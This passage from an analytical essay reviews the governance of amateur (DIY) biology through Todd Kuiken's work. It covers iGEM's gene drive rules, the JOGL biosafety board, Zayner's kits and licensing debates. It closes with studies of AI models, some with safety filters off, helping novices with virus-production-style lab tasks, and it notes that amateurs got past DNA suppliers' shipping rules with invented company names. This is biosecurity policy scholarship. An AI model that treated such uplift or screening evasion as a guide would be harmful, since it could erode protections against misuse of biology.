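The service ran for several years and then stopped taking questions. The closure notice gives no reason, but it invites foundations interested in funding a biosafety programme to get in touch. Wexler and colleagues date the Wilson Center's funding to 2013 and 2014. Kuiken's chapter adds that such a service needs liability insurance, which is very hard to get without dedicated funding. Lack of money is therefore the most likely explanation. This is awkward for self-governance, because the service depended on outside grants even though it cost little and used volunteers.

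### Contacts at the FBI

The FBI's outreach programme taught lab members what worried the bureau and whom to call about a suspicious visitor. It also showed agents what a community lab looked like, so that they would not mistake one for a methamphetamine lab. The bureau introduced members to local police and fire departments, and in 2012 it paid for amateurs to attend a joint meeting.

By 2017 a private funder was paying for the travel. Open Philanthropy's *Genspace — DIYbio and FBI Meeting* (2017) records a $15,000 grant for a meeting that April, intended to strengthen ties after a change of administration in Washington. That such a meeting was needed shows how much the arrangement relied on people knowing each other. The arrangement probably made false alarms less likely, but it would catch a dangerous person only if somebody in a lab noticed him first.

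### What the 2017 grants paid for

The same funder made the largest investment in Kuiken's approach, $706,750. Open Philanthropy's *Genspace — DIYbio Labs Project* (2017) lists $454,025 for Genspace, where Grushkin was executive director, and $252,725 for North Carolina State University. Over three years, Grushkin and Kuiken were to visit many labs and record the experiments people did and the precautions they took. They were also to hire three early-career biosafety officers, place them in three labs for a year, and have them write a manual for other labs to use.

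Kuiken told readers of Nature that amateurs were arguably ahead of the scientific establishment in thinking about safety. A year later, Open Philanthropy, a funder that admired Kuiken and Grushkin, wrote that it had looked for biosafety and biosecurity guidance for DIYbio labs and knew of none. Even basic information on the number of labs and their work was lacking. Both statements can be true if thinking about safety means having good intentions and asking for advice, rather than having written procedures.

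The grants did produce useful work. Kuiken visited labs to study them, and in August 2019 BUGSS hosted a three-day biosafety "boot camp" in Baltimore for community labs and biohackers from several countries. Professionals from ABSA International, the main association of biosafety officers, taught it. BUGSS's *Checking Ourselves Before Wrecking Ourselves* (2019) reports that the instructors encouraged participants to devise practices suited to their own labs instead of copying other people's. In October 2020 Kuiken, Grushkin and several co-authors released a 250-page Community Biology Biosafety Handbook.

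Neither Wexler and colleagues, who trace these results, nor Kuiken's chapter mentions the three resident officers, so it is unclear whether that part of the plan went ahead. It would have been the most informative part, because an officer who spends a year working alongside a lab's members can see what they actually do, not just what a manual tells them to do. Kuiken warned that the new training would need further funding to continue.

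### The iGEM model and its gene drive

"Biology Without Borders" uses iGEM as its most developed example of collective governance. By 2018 the competition had 340 teams from 42 countries. Each team must describe its project's risks on a safety form before most of its lab work begins and update the form when plans change. Teams may freely use the organisms and DNA parts on a White List but must ask permission to use anything else. iGEM bans the more dangerous classes of microbe and forbids teams to release an altered organism or put one into a person. An outside company has biosafety professionals check the forms, and a volunteer committee makes the final decisions. The committee can disqualify a team immediately but may readmit one that corrects its project. Kuiken served on that committee, and Piers Millet, his co-author on the 2013 survey, ran the safety programme.

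In 2016 a student team at the University of Minnesota tried to build a gene drive. The students did not produce a working one, but some of the components functioned. Swetlitz (2016) reported the episode for the health news site STAT in *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive*, noting that the Pentagon had expressed alarm about what terrorists might do with the technique. Gene drive experts told STAT that the project was not dangerous, and the students had built in specific precautions.

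iGEM's rules had missed it all the same. Control lists name pathogens and the parts that make them harmful. A gene drive contains neither, so every component of the project was acceptable. iGEM also relies on a team's own institution to supervise it, and the university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives and did not know that the students were working on one.

The committee began working with the team, and within months iGEM had written what Kuiken calls the world's first policy on gene drives. A team that plans to work on a gene drive must now declare it and get special permission. To get it, the students must show that they will release nothing and will follow leading researchers' best containment practices, and they must discuss the project on a call with international experts. They may buy DNA parts only from companies that screen for dangerous sequences. iGEM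 also described gene drives by what they do instead of listing their parts, which closed the gap that the Minnesota project had exposed.

This is good evidence of flexibility, since few government agencies could change their rules so quickly, but poor evidence of foresight. In March 2016 Kuiken criticised the National Academy of Sciences for taking gene drives seriously only after an experiment, and later that year iGEM also took them seriously only after an experiment. His own model suggests that both amateurs and professionals often discover a gap in the rules when someone's work exposes it, and that fixing the gap quickly matters more than who raised concerns first.

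The comparison with DIYbio is weaker still on enforcement. iGEM has influence because students want its medals, its parts and a place at its final event, although disqualifying a team does not stop its experiment. A community lab has similar influence over its members because it can refuse them a bench. DIYbio.org has no comparable sanction. When Kuiken judged that Josiah Zayner's gene-editing kits did not seem to comply with the DIYbio.org code, he could only say so in print. iGEM had influenced amateurs before, when its exclusion of their teams in 2009 led to the creation of DIYbio.org's safety working group.

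### A board without penalties

During the pandemic, amateurs came closer to having a central authority. In February 2020 Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform for open science, invited volunteers to work on Covid-19, and thousands joined. Some early ideas were alarming, such as collecting swabs that would have brought the virus into people's labs. On 11 March JOGL's head proposed a biosafety board. By early April its ten members, including Kuiken, had published 15 pages of guidelines, drawing on drafts of the grant-funded handbook. To find out how well this worked, Wexler and colleagues analysed about 1,300 pages of the volunteers' messages and other documents and interviewed 31 people.

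The members disagreed about whether the board should be able to stop a project. Most preferred only to give advice. Some thought volunteers would leave if the board gave orders, and others doubted it had any right to give them. Another question was who would be liable if an approved project hurt someone. Wexler and colleagues conclude that the board "lacked teeth" compared with oversight in institutions.

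The episode shows a tension in Kuiken's theory. Collective governance needs consent, but iGEM's rules work because they carry a penalty, and the board's members believed that amateurs would not consent to one. iGEM avoids this problem because its teams accept the penalty when they enter the competition.

JOGL had more influence than its board because it controlled the platform and gave out small grants. Grant applicants had to tick a box promising to follow the guidelines. Of the 12 project participants interviewed, nine knew of the guidelines, and eight of those nine had received a grant. The other three had not. The sample is very small, but the pattern fits Kuiken's suggestion that funders should share the responsibility. However, none of the 12 mentioned using the guidelines, partly because few projects got far enough to need them.

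Later in 2020, JOGL declined to accept a group that had published instructions for a self-administered vaccine. The board had stopped discussing JOGL's projects by then and made no formal assessment, though two interviewees thought the board's written limits had made it easier for JOGL to refuse. The group could not use JOGL's platform but was free to continue elsewhere.

### Outside oversight and the rent

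Amateur labs that govern themselves are still subject to the law. Sundaram (2021), in *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories*, argues that people debating regulation tend to ignore how much self-regulation and oversight the labs already have. She also asks whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. The Minnesota project is relevant to that question because a university with a biosafety office did not notice a gene drive, while a competition committee acted on it.

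Eireiner interviewed 23 amateur biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany between 2020 and 2022 and found that the amount of oversight differs by country. British labs that alter genes need formal approval for the premises, and in 2022 only the community labs in London and Cambridge had it. In Germany the states oversee laboratories, but amateurs can find it hard to learn which office to contact. Canada comes closest to Kuiken's ideal. Its public health agency held summits for amateurs in 2016 and 2020, offered guidance and left much of the rest to them. The Canadian interviewees warmly praised this approach, though a few worried about visitors who knew little about safety. Eireiner found her interviewees through events and referrals, so the sample probably underrepresents people who work alone at home, who are least influenced by group norms.

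All of these arrangements need labs that stay open, and many labs do not. British organisers all named money as their greatest difficulty. The pandemic cut their income from membership fees and classes while rents rose. Montreal's community lab closed its premises indefinitely in 2022, Toronto's group had become inactive, and labs in Manchester and Nottingham had also stopped operating. Each closure removes a director who could turn down a bad project and colleagues who might notice one.

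Labs that survive may be short of people to do this work. Most British organisers have day jobs and do the administration, maintenance and regulatory paperwork in their spare time. They struggle to find trained volunteers to teach beginners, who need a lot of individual attention before they can work on a project. Some long-time members speak of "zombie spaces", groups that look active online but don't reply to anyone, and Eireiner found dozens of unanswered posts from newcomers. British regulators told her that their messages sometimes got no reply either. Start-ups usually pay higher fees, which can help with the rent, but organisers said they were less likely to help with training or building up the lab.

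## Objections and later evidence

### Who used Kuiken's work

Scholars have mostly used Kuiken's work for facts about a movement that hardly anyone else had surveyed. Ikemoto (2017), in *DIY Bio*, relies on the 2013 survey for data on amateurs' education and for the finding that 8% worked only at home, but she mistakes the 305 answers to the workplace question for the whole sample. Wexler and colleagues cite Kuiken on the history of the movement's safety work and write that their results agree with earlier findings, including the survey's, that most amateurs value safety. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* cites the 2011 codes and the biosafety question service, both of which Kuiken's project at the Wilson Center had helped to create, as evidence of a responsible community.

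Other papers cite Kuiken for the opposite purpose. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* quotes his 2016 remark that the equipment for CRISPR was "already readily available" to amateurs, adds that this is still true, and uses it to show that gene editing is now within their reach. The next paragraph of Kuiken's commentary says that few amateurs seemed to be using CRISPR. Wexler and colleagues also list him among the writers who have raised concerns about amateurs hurting themselves or letting a pathogen escape. Neither paper misquotes him, but these passages leave out that he thought the risk was low.

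The field is also small, so the citations are less independent than they look. Alex Pearlman conducted all the interviews for the paper by Wexler and colleagues, co-wrote the other paper, and supplied a slide for a talk that Kuiken gave to the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in August 2020. The invitation to speak there is one sign that people in arms control were listening to him. His later position at the Congressional Research Service gave him an audience in Congress.

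### Amateurs outside the labs

The norms Kuiken described are strongest where people share a lab, attend its meetings or apply for its grants. Josiah Zayner depended on none of these. He had a doctorate from the University of Chicago and had worked in a synthetic biology lab as a NASA fellow. In November 2015 he began raising money on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo for kits that let people edit the genes of bacteria and yeast at home. He raised almost $34,000 in 30 days and eventually more than $62,000, six times his goal.

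In the Nature commentary that Scientific American republished, Kuiken wrote that he was not worried about what the kits let people do, since amateurs could already assemble DNA in the same microbes. But he objected to Zayner's conduct. The campaign video showed dishes of samples in a refrigerator next to food, and the campaign did not seem to him to comply with the DIYbio.org code. The code gives no details on safety, so the charge depends on what any trained biologist would regard as safe. Kuiken was right by that standard, because keeping food away from samples is a basic rule of laboratory work.

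In *Governance*, Koeng (2016) shared the commentary on the DIYbio forum the same day, and a member called Pieter replied a few hours later. Pieter thought Zayner's venture embodied DIYbio much better than a 2011 code of conduct. Kuiken wanted rules that amateurs had agreed on together, but Pieter answered that, after five years and many projects that were not open, peaceful or modest, "together" no longer included everybody. He also suspected that Kuiken's proposed norms for crowdfunding platforms were an attempt to control amateurs' money.

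Nobody else joined the thread, so it doesn't show how many amateurs agreed. But Pieter had found a weakness in a system based on consent, because many people had taken up the hobby since 2011 and nobody had asked for their consent.

Crowdfunding shows both the promise and the limits of Kuiken's wider plan, in which funders would also set conditions. According to Ikemoto, Kickstarter banned DIY biology kits in response to legal and environmental concerns about the glowing plant. The ban is an example of a platform using the power that Kuiken wanted platforms to use. However, it applied to one website, and Zayner raised his money on another. (The plant's developers had still not produced a glowing one by July 2017.)

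In 2016 Zayner started selling kits for making fluorescent mead, an alcoholic drink brewed from honey. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued that the yeast's glowing protein was a colour additive that nobody had shown to be safe to consume. Zayner published a statement that defended the yeast's safety and argued against regulation, and he kept selling the kits.

In 2017 he injected himself during a live broadcast with DNA intended to disable a gene that limits muscle growth, but it did not work. That year the FDA stated that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits for making them, was illegal without its authorisation. According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, the FDA has no authority over treatments that people make without any product from interstate commerce, or over instructions that are not tied to a product, and it might need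 a warrant to inspect a home. By 2023 the agency had taken no enforcement action against any individual amateur. California passed a law in 2019 requiring gene therapy kits to carry a warning against self-administration, but MIT Technology Review found no product on sale that met the law's definition of a kit.

The pandemic made self-experimentation a more serious matter. In his UNIDIR talk, *The Global “DIYbio” Community*, Kuiken followed slides on the codes and the 2019 safety training with two projects that tested them. One was a Covid-19 project by Zayner, who said he was only trying to show what was possible outside an institution, not to create a treatment or sell anything. The other was the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), the home-made vaccine group that JOGL later declined to accept. Alex Hoekstra of RaDVaC said the group wanted "engaged consent", meaning that people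 who took part should also criticise the work. Kuiken quotes both men in his slides without judging either.

Wexler and colleagues found that people on the same video call with RaDVaC remembered its outcome differently. One recalled that JOGL had "shut down" the group, and another that JOGL had neither gone along with the group nor expelled it. One interviewee pointed out that the community is whoever says they belong to it, so nobody can be expelled. Wexler and colleagues conclude that people excluded from a platform may continue in more isolated settings, with less exposure to the community's habits. They recommend that safety work also cover splinter groups and individuals.

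These cases weaken Kuiken's claim about norms more than his claim that the public faces little danger. A man who injects himself with DNA that does nothing has mainly put himself at risk, and the reports of self-experimentation up to 2023 do not appear to include serious harm. But that record partly reflects which projects people happened to choose, and the 2011 codes would not have stopped Zayner from choosing a more dangerous one.

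### Licences, bans and hidden work

Compulsory licensing is the obvious alternative if voluntary rules do not reach everyone, and the Harvard geneticist George Church has proposed it for people who practise synthetic biology. In an earlier proposal on synthetic biohazards, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes, he accepted that misuse of synthetic DNA was unlikely. He feared its consequences more than those of chemical or nuclear weapons, because organisms are cheap, spread around the world and evolve on their own. Kuiken's evidence about ordinary amateurs does not answer this argument, because Church was concerned with the size of a rare disaster, and a licence requirement would also cover the rare person who might cause one.

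German law is stricter still, prohibiting gene editing outside licensed laboratories. In 2017 the authorities publicly warned people against doing genetic engineering anywhere else.

*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* considers both approaches and sides with Kuiken, at least for now. Community labs seemed to be supervising their members adequately, with no reports of dangerous lapses, and work with dangerous microbes took more sophistication than most home labs had. An American ban might also violate constitutional protections for speech and scientific inquiry. According to the paper, the greatest benefit of self-governance is that it makes people less likely to work in secret, possibly on risky experiments.

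This last claim is plausible, but the paper gives little direct evidence for it, and its own comparisons with other hobbies suggest that licensing can work. Amateur radio operators in the United States need a federal licence, but volunteers from the hobby write the questions and run the examinations. Buyers of some model rockets must be adults and pass a background check. Owners of all but the lightest recreational drones pay $5 to register them. These hobbies still have active national associations, some of which offer members liability insurance. The comparison is imperfect because neighbours can see a rocket or a drone, and other operators can hear a radio signal, while a dish of bacteria in a kitchen goes unnoticed.

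Amateurs' own accounts provide better evidence. Members of an industry group of DNA suppliers agreed not to ship to home addresses, but amateurs reported getting around this by inventing company names, which the suppliers did not check. Eireiner's British and German interviewees were more guarded about home experiments than the Canadians, whose government took a lighter approach. Both findings suggest that restrictions make some people more secretive, but a ban that drives a few experiments out of sight could still prevent many more.

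A middle course is to license the buyers of materials. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* suggests that a consortium of community labs could issue the licences, modelled on those for amateur radio. This would apply Kuiken's idea of shared responsibility to the companies that supply DNA.

The US government has since moved some way in this direction, though not with amateurs in mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a policy that the White House released on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that verify both the customer and the sequence. Amateurs who order from these suppliers will probably face the same checks as everyone else, but those without a federal grant don't have to use them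 and can still look for an uncertified seller. Earlier in the year, a group of researchers and companies had asked Congress to make screening mandatory for all orders, which would close this gap.

Self-governance also requires an organisation to run it. According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, DIYbio.org essentially ceased operations in 2018, and its biosafety question service ended because of the cost of liability insurance. The paper proposes a new umbrella organisation and a voluntary board to review projects. Amateurs who submitted their plans could get insurance in return. If an experiment later hurt someone, a court could presume that a person who had followed the board's advice had acted reasonably.

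This is a better design than the old service because it gives even people who do not care about norms a reason to take part. But it needs more money, and the suggested sources are federal science agencies and crowdfunding. Under the paper's proposal, anyone in the community who learned of a dangerous experiment would also have an ethical duty to report it.

### Whose interests the rules serve

Lisa Ikemoto, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks amateurs conform too much to institutional science, despite DIYbio's claim to stand apart from it. The movement's founders came from synthetic biology labs and iGEM, many of its members have scientific jobs, and its best-known labs take foundation money. Genspace's supporters in 2017 included a Goldman Sachs charitable fund and Open Philanthropy, and BioCurious offered corporate workshops. Ikemoto argues that the movement is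 "ripe for capture" by the biotechnology industry because it is so close to the industry and has no developed idea of what science should be for.

Ikemoto describes how this might happen, in a sequence she says is an illustration and not a prediction. Labs make themselves attractive to corporate sponsors and begin to measure success as the industry does, by products and patents. The people who succeed are then the same graduates of elite universities who succeed in biotechnology companies. Investors arrive, and the labs come to resemble institutional ones. Open sharing does not necessarily prevent this, because companies can use freely shared parts to avoid patent disputes and then patent what they build with them.

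Ikemoto's essay gives another explanation for the early interest in safety that Kuiken admired, which is that amateurs had reason to want officials' approval. In 2004 federal agents arrested Steven Kurtz, an artist who had used harmless bacteria in museum exhibits, and prosecutors pursued him for four years before the case collapsed. The FBI raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 before it turned to friendly outreach. In 2010 Bobe joked that 30% of the people on DIYbio's email list were spammers and 70% were law-enforcement officials. The amateurs who wrote a code of ethics in 2011 had good reason to want one that officials would like. Ikemoto allows that the codes may be evidence of real self-regulation, but adds that they may be "simply window dressing".

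The two explanations are compatible, since people who fear prosecution can also care about safety. A lab that checks its members' experiments makes them safer whatever its motive. The motive matters more for what the rules leave out. Ikemoto complains that amateurs accepted the industry's short list of harms (to health, the environment and property) and did not ask who benefits from biotechnology or who gets to take part. Kuiken's programmes fit that description because they brought in biosafety officers, the FBI and disarmament specialists, who are well placed to advise on spills and weapons but have no special authority on questions of justice.

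Parts of her case are overstated. She cites the 2013 survey for the claim that most DIY biologists are professional scientists, although only about 15% of the respondents had studied biology at doctoral level. She also mentions an exception to the commercial pattern, the Open Insulin Project, which began at a community lab in Oakland in 2015. It aims to have local groups make insulin and sell it for $7 a vial, when commercial insulin costs $175 to $300. The labs that have closed in Britain and Canada since she wrote did so for lack of money, which suggests that companies were not eager to take them over. Her warning applies better to the labs that remain open, since some of them now depend on the higher fees that start-ups pay.

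### Skill as a barrier

Kuiken always argued first that amateurs could not make a dangerous virus even if they tried. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, by three social scientists at King's College London, makes the fullest case for this. It divides tacit knowledge into know-how that somebody could write down but has not, bodily skills that come only with practice, and knowledge that a team of different specialists develops by working together. Professional scientists pick up all three kinds in their laboratories, but an amateur working alone has no colleagues to help.

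The evidence comes from observing people who tried to do laboratory work. Experienced members of a Manchester group said it had taken them weeks to learn to use a micropipette, a hand-held tool for measuring tiny volumes of liquid. A student on one iGEM team gave up on bench work because the project was too short to learn the basics, and the trained biologists did it instead. The paper compares synthetic biology to aircraft manufacture, where standard parts have not made it possible for any member of the public to build an airliner.

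These observations show that beginners struggle, but not how long a determined beginner would keep struggling, and a few weeks of practice with a pipette is a small obstacle. The paper also identifies a conundrum in synthetic biologists' promise to make biology easy to engineer, because the more they succeed, the less protection tacit knowledge gives. Church's estimate that somebody could edit human embryos in a hacker space for less than $2,000 assumed a person who already had the skills.

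AI systems may now supply some of the teaching that amateurs lacked. Kuiken has written about AI and biology as a congressional analyst, whose role is to set out options without recommending one. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, Kuiken (2023) pointed out that limits on access to AI models, or on their training data or capabilities, could also affect the design tools biologists use. In April 2025 he returned to North Carolina State University to give a talk with the same title on the technology's benefits and concerns about its safety and security.

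Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with lab work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped BSL-2 lab, without human guidance, to complete tasks modelled on making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models, with some safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group got further through almost every stage, and its pooled estimated success on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The high failure rate supports Kuiken. However, nine beginners finished without a teacher, five of them without AI, which is more than the 2013 report would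 have led readers to expect, although they were not making a dangerous virus.

A later analysis of the same trial makes the barrier look lower. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. By the original count, 56 people had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them had succeeded, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the AI. The 29 may have been more able than the other participants, so 41% may be too high for the average beginner. But the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and a beginner using one today would lose less time to bad advice than the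 trial's participants did.
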